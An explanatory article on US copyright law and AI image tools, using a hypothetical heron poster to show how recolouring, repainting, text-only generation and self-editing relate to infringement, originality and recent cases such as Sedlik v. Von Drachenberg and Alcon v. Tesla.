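# Copyright and originality when AI image tools rework human-made designs

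## How AI tools rework a design, and the copyright terms involved

AI image tools produce or alter pictures in response to written instructions. Most can also recolour, repaint or extend an existing picture. US copyright law gives the maker of a picture control over copies of it and over new works based on it. Putting a designer's work through an AI image tool therefore raises the questions of whether the result infringes the designer's rights and whether the person who ran the tool owns any rights in the result. The tests for the two have little in common, though people tend to take the answer to one as an answer to both.

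The tools are quick and cheap. The German developer Black Forest Labs announced its newest model on 3 December in *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), which gives an editing time of 4.0 to 4.5 seconds and a price from 1.5 cents for a one-megapixel image. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products.

### The heron poster

In a hypothetical case, a freelance designer draws a poster and sells prints of it. A heron stands left of centre on one leg, with its neck folded into an S. Reeds cross the bird's body at a slant, and the right-hand edge of the sheet cuts a low sun in half. The colours are flat slate blue and ochre. She drew the poster by hand, without AI, and nobody commissioned it. She still holds the copyright. Four later pictures resemble the poster.

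In Version 1, a rival saves the poster from the designer's website, uploads it to an AI tool and tells it to replace the slate blue with crimson and the ochre with pink. The tool recolours the poster but leaves the drawing intact.

In Version 2, the rival uses the tool to turn the uploaded poster into an oil painting. The tool adds brushstrokes and shading, but the heron's stance and the positions of the reeds and the half sun stay the same.

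To make version 3, the rival uploads no image and just types a request for a poster of a heron among reeds at sunset. The resulting picture looks a good deal like the designer's.

In version 4, the designer uploads her own poster and has the tool turn it into a winter scene, with snow on the reeds and the heron she drew still recognisable.

Much of the legal analysis turns on what passed from the poster into the new picture, and that depends on how the tool works.

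### Covering a picture with noise and cleaning it again

Many image tools use a diffusion model. Developers train the model by adding known amounts of random noise to pictures, and it learns to predict the noise so that software can subtract it. To generate a picture from text, the software starts with pure noise. The model predicts what to subtract, given the prompt (the text instruction), and after perhaps 50 rounds a picture remains. Version 3, the text-only heron, can be made this way.

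Each run begins with fresh noise, so the same prompt usually gives a different heron. Users of the image generator Midjourney can fix the starting noise with a number called a seed and then get nearly identical pictures from a repeated prompt, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025). This document (the "Part 2 report") sets out the Office's view of when work made with AI can have copyright.

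Image-to-image generation starts from an uploaded picture and not from text alone. Hugging Face's *Image-to-image*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source library, gives the sequence. The software compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, its latent form, and adds noise to that grid. The model takes the noisy grid together with the prompt and predicts the noise, and the software removes what the model predicted. After the last round a decoder expands the cleaned grid into a full picture. The noising step follows a short formula:

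x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the uploaded picture in compressed form, ε is a grid of random numbers from the normal distribution, and x_t is the mixture at noise level t. As t rises, ᾱ_t falls from near 1 towards 0, so the weight on the picture shrinks and the weight on the noise grows. The squares of the two weights add to 1, which keeps the mixture at a roughly constant scale.

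The idea of stopping part-way goes back to *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021), which started the denoising from an intermediate mixture of image and noise. Earlier methods of this family had started only from pure noise. With SDEdit, a user could paint a few coarse strokes of colour, add some noise and get back a realistic photograph with the same layout. McCormick (2022) describes the process in Stable Diffusion, a popular open model, as covering a real image with noise, from which the model "recovers" something much closer to that image than it would from pure noise.

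Users control the amount of noise with a setting named strength, which runs from 0 to 1. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* gives a default of 0.8 for one such tool and says that a value of 1 essentially ignores the upload. The software multiplies strength by the number of steps to get how many steps of noise it adds, and it takes the same number of steps to remove the noise. If the rival feeds the heron poster to a tool with 50 steps, the software adds 50 × 0.3 = 15 steps of noise at strength 0.3 and 40 steps at strength 0.8.

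How much of the poster remains in the mixture depends on the noise schedule, which lists how much noise each level adds. The code in a programmers' forum thread, *How to create image to image using stable diffusion manually*, uses a schedule of 1,000 fine levels with a noise rate that climbs from 0.00085 to 0.012. With those values, the poster's weight, √ᾱ_t, is about 0.77 at strength 0.3, and the noise weight is 0.64. At strength 0.8, the weights are about 0.19 and 0.98. The poster therefore supplies roughly 59 per cent of the mixture's variance at strength 0.3 and just under 4 per cent at strength 0.8.

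Four per cent can be enough to preserve a composition. The noise at each point of the grid is independent of the noise at neighbouring points, so it averages out over an area, while a large shape does not. Averaged over an even patch of 100 points, the noise weight falls from 0.98 to about 0.1, which is half the poster's 0.19. The dark shape of the heron against a pale sky can therefore survive 40 steps of noise, while the line of a single feather is lost. The model supplies new detail, guided by the prompt. At strength 0.3, much finer detail survives, and the output tends to be the same poster with altered surfaces.

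Meng and colleagues measured this trade-off on stroke paintings. They scored realism by a statistical comparison with real photographs, and faithfulness by the squared distance between the output and the user's strokes. More noise made the results more realistic and less faithful, and starting points between 0.3 and 0.6, on a scale where 1 is pure noise, worked well for reasonable inputs. They also proved an upper limit on the squared distance that holds with high probability and shrinks to zero along with the noise, so a low setting keeps the output close to the upload. A high setting allows the output to differ more but does not guarantee that it will, so a strength of 0.8 does not prove that the new picture is free of the old one.

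Users can also run the process several times, using each output as the next input. After four passes, the heron may look very different from the poster, even if each pass changed it only slightly.

Plain image-to-image is poorly suited to version 1, because a clean recolouring needs finer control. Broad areas of colour survive the noise best, so a noise setting low enough to keep the drawing tends to keep the slate blue too, while one high enough to change the colours also alters the lines. The method is better suited to version 2, the oil painting.

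### Masks, outlines and written instructions

In inpainting, the user paints a mask over part of a picture, and the software regenerates that part while keeping the rest as it was in the original. Meng and colleagues had already described an extension of this kind. In FLUX 3.1, the mask determines which pixels can change, and Black Forest Labs demonstrates this by turning one seat bright yellow in rows of pale blue auditorium seats. If the rival masks only the sky of the heron poster and asks for storm clouds, the result keeps the designer's heron and reeds.

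Another technique extracts one kind of information from a picture and discards the rest. A ControlNet is an additional network that steers generation with a second image, such as a map of edges, a depth map or a scribble. According to Hugging Face, the output preserves the information in that image. Some ControlNets work from a stick figure that marks the joints of a body. If the rival reduces the heron poster to its edges and generates a new picture from them, the poster's colour is lost but its contours remain, and they are most of what the designer drew. A stick figure of the heron's pose carries far less, hardly more than the fact that a long-legged bird is standing with its neck bent. Two people can therefore take very different amounts from the poster and both truthfully say they used it only as a guide.

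The instruction-based editors of late 2026 do not need most of this apparatus. The user uploads a picture and describes the change in writing. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Blattmann and colleagues, 2025) presented a single model that both generates and edits images by adding the uploaded picture to the sequence of data the model processes. Its successor, FLUX.2, splits the prompt, the reference picture and the noise into small units (tokens) and processes them together, so that every token can draw on every other (Ge, Gandikota and colleagues, *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, 2026).

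The model therefore uses the upload differently than image-to-image diffusion does. The new picture starts as pure noise, and the whole poster, with no noise added, serves as a reference. Hugging Face's *Flux2* lists no strength setting among the model's controls. One variant stores what it computed from the reference picture at the first step and reuses it at every later step.

With such a tool, how much of the poster survives depends on the wording of the instruction and on how the model responds to it, so the calculation with 15 and 40 steps does not apply. Black Forest Labs states in its editing guide for FLUX 3 that there is no edit mode, mask or strength setting and that the prompt alone determines what happens to the images. FLUX 3.1 has since added a mask. An instruction can specify a colour by its hex code, the six-character code for an exact shade. In one of the company's examples,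 a short instruction of this kind turns pink house fronts deep blue and leaves the branches in front of them unchanged. Version 1 needs an instruction of about the same length. Version 2 needs only a request for oil paint, and a user who prefers a particular painter's style can upload a second picture as a model for it, since the editor combines up to ten.

Such tools sometimes change parts of the picture that the user did not ask them to change. Black Forest Labs promises on its product page, *FLUX 3 Image*, that everything the user did not touch stays exactly where it was, but its guide for developers advises them to check the result when exact colours or unchanged pixels matter. A recolouring may thus contain small, unrequested changes to the drawing. These would do little to hide the copying, and the rival could hardly take credit for them.

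Ge and colleagues also found that the text tokens absorb visual content from the reference picture while the model runs, so the contributions of the words and the upload are not cleanly separated. Comparing version 2 with the heron poster side by side will show more about what it took from the poster than examining the software will.

### What copyright protects

The Copyright Act of 1976 protects "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A work is fixed once it exists in a form stable enough for people to see or copy it for more than a passing moment. Ink on paper and saved image files qualify, but a poster that the designer has only described to a friend does not.

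Originality has a narrower meaning in law than in a design studio. The Supreme Court defined it in Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service (1991), a dispute over a publisher that had copied listings from a telephone company's directory. A work is original if its author created it without copying it from another work and if it shows at least a small amount of creativity. As the U.S. Copyright Office notes in the Part 2 report, the Court held that even a slight degree of creativity is enough and that most works easily meet this requirement. The telephone company had put some effort into its listings, but an alphabetical list of subscribers lacked even that slight creativity, and the Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory that effort alone could be enough.

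Originality does not require novelty either. The poster is original even though artists have drawn herons among reeds for centuries, because the designer drew it herself and made her own choices of line and arrangement. The author must also be human, which has large consequences for AI output.

Feist also limits copyright protection to the parts of a work that are original to the author. The Copyright Office relied on this part of Feist in its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court brief against the artist Jason Allen. Allen had sued over the Office's refusal to register a picture he had generated with Midjourney and then retouched. A picture can contain both protected and unprotected parts, and pictures made with AI tools very often do.

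Copyright covers expression, the particular way someone carries out an idea, but not the idea itself. Section 102(b) of the Act excludes ideas, concepts and methods, among other things. In the heron poster, the idea is a heron among reeds at sunset, and anyone may draw one. The expression is the outline of this heron, the slant of the reeds across its body, the half sun at the edge and the way the designer fitted them together. There is no sharp boundary between idea and expression. A heron on one leg with a folded neck is still close to the idea, because herons do stand like that, but the exact curve the designer gave the neck is her expression.

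Copyright does not protect style. In Dave Grossman Designs v. Bortin (1972), a federal court in Illinois explained that Picasso might hold a copyright in a Cubist portrait of three women, but that any other artist could paint three women in a Cubist style, provided the new painting did not substantially copy Picasso's. By the same reasoning, the designer cannot object when a rival draws a kingfisher in flat slate blue and ochre, even if the look plainly comes from her work.

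Section 106 of the Act gives a copyright owner a set of exclusive rights. The most important for a picture are the rights to reproduce it, prepare derivative works based on it, distribute copies and display it in public. A derivative work recasts, transforms or adapts an earlier work, as a film adapts a novel. Infringement means exercising any of these rights without the owner's permission or a legal excuse such as fair use. An AI reworking can involve several of the rights at once. The rival behind version 2 copies the poster to upload it, arguably prepares a derivative work by having the tool repaint it, and distributes copies by selling prints.

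The designer has these rights from the moment she makes the poster, without registering it, as the U.S. Copyright Office notes in its brief against Allen. The Office registers a work by entering it in its records after an examiner has checked that the material qualifies. The owner of a US work must generally have registered it, or have been refused registration, before suing for infringement. Early registration also lets the owner seek statutory damages and lawyers' fees.

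### Infringement and ownership as separate questions

A designer who sues a rival for reworking her poster with an AI tool must show that she owns a valid copyright in the poster, that the rival copied from it, and that the new picture takes enough of its protected expression, a test lawyers call substantial similarity. Whether anyone owns the new picture is a separate question, which depends on how much of its expression came from a human and from which one.

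Whether an AI output infringes an existing copyright is a separate question from whether it has a copyright of its own, and any combination of answers is possible. Version 1 is not free for the rival to sell just because the AI recolouring has no new copyright, since the designer still holds the copyright in the underlying drawing. Even if version 3 infringes nothing, the person who typed the prompt does not necessarily own it, because being free to make a picture does not include the right to stop others from copying it.

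Version 1, the recolouring, most likely infringes because it reproduces the whole drawing. The rival most likely has no copyright in the new version, having only told the software to swap two colours. In the Part 2 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors, though it based that conclusion on the technology generally available in January 2025.

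Someone can also own the copyright in part of an infringing work. If the rival writes a poem about the bird and prints it on a calendar page under version 1, the picture still infringes, but the rival owns the copyright in the poem because it is the rival's own expression, fixed on paper. The poem's separateness from the picture supports the rival's claim, because the Act denies protection to any part of a work that uses borrowed material unlawfully.

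Version 3, the text-only heron, probably doesn't infringe the designer's copyright, so the designer cannot stop the rival from selling it. The rival uploaded nothing, and the two pictures share only an idea and some coincidental similarities, unless the model reproduced the poster from its training data, as such models occasionally do. The new picture probably isn't protected by copyright either, so the rival cannot stop the designer or anyone else from printing it.

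Version 4, the winter scene, does not infringe copyright, because the designer may adapt her own poster. In the Office's view, human authors keep their copyright in whatever work of theirs remains perceptible in an AI output, which here covers the heron. Her claim to the snow is weaker because she only asked for it in words. If she had sold her copyright in the poster to a client before uploading it, the winter scene could infringe the client's rights, even though the heron is her own work.

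## When a recoloured or repainted version infringes the original

To win against the rival over version 1 or version 2, the designer must prove ownership, copying and substantial similarity, usually in that order. She should be able to prove ownership easily. If she registered the poster within five years of publishing it, the court presumes the copyright is valid, and the rival must show otherwise, for instance by proving that she traced the heron from an older picture.

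Copying is a question of fact. The rival uploaded the poster to make both versions, so the saved file, the account history in the AI tool or an admission could prove it. When nobody uploaded anything, as with version 3, the designer has to rely on indirect evidence. Proving copying is not enough to win the case, because everyone is free to copy an idea. In Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin (2020), a dispute over the opening of "Stairway to Heaven", the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, said a plaintiff must show both copying and "unlawful appropriation". The second term means taking enough protected expression to make the works substantially similar.

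Copyright law has no rule that changing a design by 20 or 30 per cent makes it a new one, though some designers go by that rule of thumb. Judges look at what the later picture took from the original, and they have held since at least the 1930s that an infringer is not excused by how much of the new work is his own. The two appeals courts that decide the most copyright cases use different tests to measure what was taken.

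### The ordinary observer in New York

The Second Circuit, which hears appeals from the federal courts of New York, Connecticut and Vermont, usually applies a test from Peter Pan Fabrics v. Martin Weiner (1960). In that case, one maker of dress fabric had copied another's ornamental pattern with some differences in the figures and their layout. Judge Learned Hand asked how the two patterns would strike an ordinary person who was not looking for differences. He thought such a person would tend to overlook them and "regard their aesthetic appeal as the same". Because the cloth was for dresses, which people see from a few feet away, he gave little weight to variations visible only under close inspection. People also see a poster on a wall from a distance, so much the same reasoning applies to it.

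Many designs contain material that the plaintiff did not create. The fabric in Folio Impressions v. Byer California (1991) set roses against a background from the public domain, which anyone could use. For such works, the Second Circuit calls for a "more discerning" observer, who ignores the borrowed material and compares only what the plaintiff contributed.

Defendants like the "more discerning observer" test because nearly every picture breaks down into parts that nobody owns. In Knitwaves v. Lollytogs (1995), a company that made children's sweaters decorated with autumn leaves and squirrels sued a competitor over similar sweaters. The competitor wanted the court to remove every unprotected element and compare what was left. The judges refused, pointing out that by that logic no painting could be original, since painters have used all the colours before. Even under this test, courts therefore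 consider how the plaintiff chose and combined the elements, and the overall look of the result.

The rival would certainly ask for the more discerning test, arguing that anyone may use herons, reeds and sunsets. If the judge agreed, the designer's case would be only slightly weaker, because the comparison would still include how she drew and arranged them.

Federal judges in New York can also decide the point early. In *Green v. Harbach* (2018), the Southern District of New York dismissed a copyright suit, relying on the Second Circuit's rule that a judge may compare the works on a motion to dismiss when the complaint attaches them. A weak case can therefore end before the defendant hands over any documents, including records of what went into an AI tool.

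Courts still use these tests. In March 2026, McMahon (2026) ended *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney*, a suit begun in 2022 in which a novelist accused the author of the best-selling *Crave* books of copying her unpublished vampire-and-werewolf romance. According to Loeb & Loeb's law firm summary, *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026), the judge found that the similarities were tropes common to the genre, which no author can own. Courts compare AI-generated text in a similar way. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let authors pursue a claim over ChatGPT's output. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that Stein relied on two outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels to find enough similarity for the case to continue.

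### The Ninth Circuit's two-part test

In California, the plaintiff has to pass two tests of similarity. The extrinsic test objectively compares specific features of the works, often with expert help. The judge filters out whatever copyright does not protect and can end the case if the works have too little left in common. In the intrinsic test, the jury decides whether an ordinary reasonable person would find the "total concept and feel" of the two works substantially similar. This test goes back to a 1970 dispute over greeting cards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace ‘Similarity’ Test*.

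Filtering out unprotected elements can leave little protection for pictures of animals. In Satava v. Lowry (2003), a sculptor who made glass jellyfish inside clear glass sued another who did the same. The Ninth Circuit held that nobody could own the features that jellyfish have in nature or those that follow from the glass technique. This left the sculptor with a "thin" copyright, which protects only against virtually identical copies. A rival in California could argue that the designer's copyright is also thin because her heron's stance is natural. That argument is weaker for the poster than for the jellyfish, since an artist composing a whole sheet has many more choices to make.

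The intrinsic test may not survive much longer. The photographer Jeffrey Sedlik sued the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, over a tattoo of his portrait of the jazz musician Miles Davis. Haug Partners' *Intrinsic Test Called into Question as Ninth Circuit Affirms Jury Verdict* explains that Von Drachenberg carefully traced the photograph and reproduced it as a photorealistic tattoo on a client's arm, and that the facts were largely undisputed. The jury still found that the tattoo and the photograph did not share a total concept and feel. According to Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Inks Affirmance for Kat Von D*, the jurors found no substantial similarity in the tattoo, a sketch and four social media posts. Von Drachenberg conceded that four other posts, which contained copies of the photograph itself, were similar, but the jury found that they were fair use.

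In January 2026, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld the verdict in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026) because the intrinsic question is for the jury. Two of the judges wrote separately to criticise the test they had applied. Judge Wardlaw objected that it protects the public's "spontaneous" impression instead of the creator's work. Judge Johnstone objected that it affects the two sides unequally. Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026) summarises his point: a losing defendant can often get an appeals court to re-examine the extrinsic test, while a plaintiff has almost no way to challenge a jury's finding that the works do not feel alike.

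On 9 June 2026 Chief Judge Murguia (2026), in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, announced that a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges had voted to rehear the case en banc, before a larger panel that can overrule the court's precedents. The order also vacated the earlier panel's opinion. Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reports that Sedlik's lawyers urged the court to abolish the intrinsic test at the argument in the autumn. The judges appear not to have ruled yet. Until they do, the older decisions that established the test still bind trial judges in the western states.

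The case bears directly on AI repainting because Von Drachenberg did by hand roughly what the rival does with software in version 2, moving a picture into another medium while keeping its contours. If an infringement claim over tracing that close can fail before a jury, the designer cannot count on winning in California merely by proving the upload. A more objective test would give her grounds for appeal if a jury ruled against her, and HHR Art Law expects that dropping or reworking the intrinsic part of the test could bring the Ninth Circuit closer to other courts.

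### What a change of colour does to a claim

Copyright does not protect a colour by itself, and the Copyright Office's regulations exclude mere variations of colouring from registration. But in Boisson v. Banian (2001), a case about alphabet quilts, the Second Circuit accepted that an original arrangement of colours can form part of an author's protected expression. A designer who uses slate blue and ochre therefore owns neither colour, but her arrangement of them may count when a court compares her design with an alleged copy.

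In the sweater case, the matching colours helped the plaintiff, Knitwaves, because they made the sweaters look more alike. Lollytogs had used the same leaf and squirrel motifs, stitched them on in the same way against very similar backgrounds, and chosen virtually the same colour scheme. The Second Circuit found infringement even though the leaves and squirrels were not identical. A defendant who changes the colours removes that evidence of similarity, but the plaintiff can still point to the motifs, stitching and backgrounds.

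The result depends partly on which observer test the court applies. In Hamil America v. GFI (1999), a case about a floral dress fabric, the defendant asked for the "more discerning observer" test. The Second Circuit applied the ordinary observer test instead, because the plaintiff's pattern did not borrow from the public domain. It upheld a finding of infringement although the two patterns differed in some details. By the same reasoning, someone who recolours a wholly original floral design cannot exclude the flowers as common property and argue that only the colours remain to be compared. Fabric buyers are also used to seeing one pattern in several colour combinations, called colourways, and think of them as the same pattern.

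In Unicolors v. Urban Outfitters (2017), a case about a patterned dress, the Ninth Circuit used its list of objective features of a visual work, which includes colour, subject matter, shapes, materials and arrangement. The trial judge had ruled for the fabric company Unicolors without a trial, which is unusual for a copyright plaintiff, and the appeals court agreed. It found the prints so similar that, despite slight variations, a jury had nothing to decide.

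None of these decisions depended on a complete change of palette like the rival's, so they do not settle version 1 by themselves, but they support the same conclusion. Colour is one of several features in a drawn design, and it rarely accounts for most of the author's work. An abstract canvas of stacked rectangles would be a harder case, because a tool that replaced all its colours might leave little except the rectangles.

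### The right to make derivative works

The designer can also accuse the rival of infringing her right to prepare derivative works under section 106(2) of the Copyright Act. Section 101 defines a derivative work as one based on one or more earlier works. Its examples include translations, film versions, abridgments and art reproductions, and the list ends with "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted". Editorial revisions and other modifications also count if, as a whole, they represent an original work of authorship.

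Courts read "based on" more narrowly than its literal meaning, which could cover any picture that the poster inspired. According to the committee report that accompanied the Act, an infringing work must incorporate some portion of the original. In Litchfield v. Spielberg (1984), a suit over the film *E.T.*, the Ninth Circuit held that a work is not derivative unless it is substantially similar to the earlier one. A designer who relies on the adaptation right must therefore still meet the similarity tests.

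The adaptation right also overlaps heavily with the right of reproduction. The designer can claim that version 2 infringes both, though she cannot collect twice for the same loss. The distinction matters mainly in unusual cases. According to the committee report, an improvised performance can infringe the adaptation right even if nobody records it, whereas reproduction requires a physical or digital copy. The distinction also matters when an owner has licensed one right without the other. A print shop with permission to reproduce the heron poster does not automatically have permission to recolour its sky crimson.

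Courts disagree about how small a change can be and still produce a derivative work. The disagreement arose from the business of Albuquerque A.R.T., which bought art books, notecards and prints, mounted the pictures on ceramic tiles and sold the tiles. In Mirage Editions v. Albuquerque A.R.T. (1988), about pictures by Patrick Nagel cut from a book, the Ninth Circuit held that each tile was an infringing derivative work. The first-sale doctrine lets the owner of a lawful copy pass that copy on, so the company could resell the book, but the judges did not think the doctrine allowed it to make something new from the pages.

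Nine years later the Seventh Circuit reached the opposite result in Lee v. A.R.T. Co. (1997), where the company had glued notecards and small lithographs by the artist Annie Lee to tiles. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that gluing a card to a tile did not recast, transform or adapt it any more than framing a painting does. He warned that under Lee's theory any alteration, however slight, would need the artist's permission, and a collector who changed a frame could be an infringer. There was also an economic argument that Lee had already received her price for each picture, because the company used one purchased card for every tile it sold.

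That last argument is the one that fails for AI tools. The rival in version 1 does not use up a purchased print for each recoloured poster. One saved file can yield any number of them, and the designer is paid for none. If the rival instead bought her prints and mounted each one behind red glass, the two courts might well disagree about it. With a digital recolouring the disagreement hardly matters, since even a judge who thought the change too trivial to make a derivative work would be looking at an unauthorised reproduction. (Whether the rival could own such a change is a different matter, and triviality counts heavily there.)

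### Santora v. Hachette

An accusation of AI use adds little to an infringement claim when the new pictures do not match the originals, as an illustrator's suit against Hachette Book Group shows. Robert Santora, a freelance artist, had made covers for ten books by the romance and thriller novelist Sandra Brown. Hachette, her publisher, later issued her books with new covers. In June 2025 Santora sued, claiming that the new covers were unlicensed derivatives of his work (Weld, 2025, *Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations*).

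The original complaint mentioned AI in one sentence, which Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* reprints. Santora alleged "upon information and belief" that Hachette had created or authorised the covers "by techniques such as artificial intelligence", using his copyrighted artwork. Lawyers use "upon information and belief" when a plaintiff suspects something but does not know it first-hand. "Such as" weakens the allegation further by making AI only one possible method. Hachette denied the allegation and said its own human designers had made the covers. Most news coverage still treated the suit as an AI case.

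A federal judge in New York dismissed the suit in July 2026 because Santora had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the new covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. The result therefore did not depend on how Hachette made the covers.

The features Santora relied on help to explain why similarity was hard to show. *Romancing the AI*, a comment on the new suit by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, describes them as Brown's name in a large sans-serif font and a more streamlined, unified look than her earlier covers had. Anyone may use a large font or a sleek, modern style. The firm saw a possible argument for Santora, because a particular combination of layout, composition, colours and lettering can be protected even when each part is free to use, provided the combination reflects creative choices and the defendant copied that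 same combination. This is difficult to show for romance covers because so many already share the same dramatic lighting, couples and bold type.

A judge comparing the heron poster with version 2 would have much more copied detail to consider, because the software left every reed where it was. If the rival had taken only the poster's flat colours and uncluttered look, the designer would have been in about the same position as Santora.

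### Alcon v. Tesla and the uploaded picture

Even if the finished image differs enough from the original to avoid infringing it, the owner may still be able to sue over the upload. Alcon Entertainment, which owns the film *Blade Runner 2049*, has made that argument against Tesla and Elon Musk. Alcon had refused to let Tesla use imagery from the film at an event on 10 October 2024. Musk then showed a slide that Fortune (2024) described as a figure in a trench coat looking out over a desolate, orange-lit landscape, resembling a well-known scene with Ryan Gosling's character.

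Alcon says Tesla had about five hours to change its plans after the refusal and already had a high-resolution copy of the film's main publicity still. It alleges that the defendants put this still, or even the whole film, into an AI image generator and asked for an image from the scene in which the character K surveys a ruined Las Vegas. According to Reason (2026), Alcon claims that copying the still into the generator violated its right of reproduction, and that the resulting image separately violated its right to make derivative works because it was substantially similar to the film.

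Tesla and Musk asked the court to dismiss the claim. They argued that the slide was not substantially similar to anything Alcon could protect, and that it made no difference how they had produced it. They said any copying along the way was "intermediate copying", which nobody can sue over.

Judge Wu (2026) rejected the argument in a tentative ruling on 3 February in *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc*. Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) reports that the court denied the motion. The defendants had quoted Wu's remark in an earlier case, DuMond v. Reilly, that the method of copying "matters not at all". Wu explained that the plaintiff in DuMond had complained only about a finished book, whereas Alcon complained about both the finished slide and the copy made in the process of producing it. This theory of "literal copying" did not seem to require an assessment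 of substantial similarity. The alleged upload was more plausible, though, because the slide generally resembled the publicity still.

Section 106(1) of the Copyright Act covers the reproduction of a work in copies, and the Act defines a copy as a material object in which the work is fixed. Storing a picture on a server creates such a copy, whatever the software later does with it. The stored file also matches the original exactly, so their similarity is not in dispute. It is less clear whether a service makes a copy if it holds the picture in memory for only an instant. In a 2008 case about remote video recorders, the Second Circuit decided that data held in a buffer for 1.2 seconds was not fixed for long enough to be a copy.

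Wu presented the result partly as a response to new technology, and suggested that decisions from before AI, even one from 2017, might now be of limited use. But the principle is older than the technology. In Sega v. Accolade (1992), a company had copied the code of Sega's video games to study it and then write compatible games. The Ninth Circuit held that such copying could infringe even if the finished games did not, and then excused it as fair use. Defendants can cite See v. Durang (1983), where the same court dismissed a playwright's suit and remarked that copying deleted or disguised beyond recognition is not copying. However, that suit was about a finished play, and the remark is hard to apply to a complete, unaltered file that somebody saved and used.

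At this stage a judge must take the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so Wu did not decide whether anyone uploaded anything. Tesla and Musk insist that the common image generators could not accept a film, but Wu could not consider that yet because it was not in the complaint. Wu also left open whether the slide is substantially similar to the film.

Wu also put off deciding fair use. This defence excuses some unauthorised copying after a court weighs four factors, and the defendants must prove it. Wu thought at least three factors needed more facts or were too uncertain to decide on the complaint alone: the purpose of the use, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. On market effect, Alcon alleges that car brands compete to pay for a tie-in with its film, and that it was discussing an exclusive arrangement with one of them for a *Blade Runner* television series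 when Tesla's event took place. Wu expected a proper assessment of fair use at summary judgment at the earliest, after the parties have exchanged evidence.

A claim based on the upload alone might bring a freelance designer little money. If the finished picture takes nothing from hers, she will struggle to trace any of the rival's profits to the copying, though she could still ask for the licence fee she might have charged. She could claim statutory damages without tracing profits, but only if she registered the work early enough. These damages run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The upload claim may help her more before trial, because if it survives a motion to dismiss, she can demand the files, prompts and settings the rival used.

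### Versions 1 and 2 under the tests

The designer has a very strong case over version 1. An ordinary observer in New York would take it and the heron poster for the same design in two colour schemes. A more discerning observer would disregard the idea of a heron among reeds and still find the designer's outline and arrangement repeated throughout. Under the Ninth Circuit's extrinsic test, the subject matter, shapes and arrangement match and only the colours differ. Even if her copyright is thin, the rival might still lose, because the drawing is virtually identical. The remaining risk in California is that a jury finds the crimson sheet different in feel, but the match is close enough that she could ask the judge to rule for her without a trial, as Unicolors did.

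A change of medium is not a defence, although the rival in version 2 has a stronger argument because a painted surface can change a picture's mood considerably. In Rogers v. Koons (1992), the sculptor Jeff Koons had sent a workshop a photograph of a couple holding a row of puppies, with written instructions to copy it closely in three dimensions. He had the puppies painted blue and put flowers in the couple's hair. The Second Circuit found that an ordinary person would recognise the photograph in the sculpture, and it also rejected Koons's fair use defence. Koons's instructions served much the same purpose as the rival's prompt, and his sculpture differed more from the photograph than an oil-paint effect does from the poster.

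The designer would therefore probably win a claim over version 2 in New York. Her position is less secure in California as long as the intrinsic test stands, because the jury in Sedlik found no substantial similarity between a photograph and a photorealistic tattoo traced from it. Those two works are arguably closer to each other than a flat poster and an oil painting. But that verdict does not bind other juries, and another jury could easily find the painted heron substantially similar to the original.

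The outcome also depends on how the rival ran the tool. At a high noise setting, the heron might turn its head, the reeds might stand upright and the sun might move away from the edge so that all of it shows. Each such change leaves less of the designer's expression in the new picture. Once the two pictures share only a heron, some reeds and a sunset, the new picture itself would no longer infringe under either court's test. But the rival would still have saved and uploaded the designer's file without permission, and the designer could sue over that on the theory that Wu allowed to go forward.

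## Telling copying from independent generation

Versions 1 and 2 begin with an uploaded file, so the rival can hardly deny copying. Version 3 begins with only a typed request, and whether its resemblance to the poster matters in law depends on where it came from.

### Independent creation

A copyright owner, unlike a patent owner, cannot stop someone who independently arrives at the same picture. Judge Learned Hand (1936) gave the standard illustration in *Sheldon et al. v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation et al*, a suit by two playwrights against a film studio. He imagined a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and who "by some magic" composed it anew. That man would be an author and could stop others from copying his poem, though they could still copy Keats's. For the same reason, Hand wrote, someone who comes after an author does no wrong unless he "pirates" the author's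 work.

Independent creation is a complete defence, so if a jury accepts it, the claim fails however similar the two works are. The Ninth Circuit's *17.1 Preliminary Instruction—Copyright*, a model text that trial judges in the western states adapt for juries, applies the same rule when the similarity comes from coincidence or a shared older source.

The studio in Sheldon submitted many earlier plays to show that the plaintiffs' plot was old. Hand replied that a work need not be new to be copyrighted, but he accepted that the older plays could be evidence on whether the studio had copied. A defendant's denial of copying is easier to believe if he had other sources that would have served just as well. The rival can likewise point to centuries of heron pictures as other possible sources.

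### How courts infer copying

Plaintiffs rarely have a witness to the copying, so courts let them prove it indirectly. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity*, a designer can show that a rival had access to her poster and that the two works are substantially similar. Without proof of access, she can instead show a likeness so striking that coincidence cannot explain it. Either showing creates a presumption of copying, which the rival can rebut by proving that the likeness has another cause.

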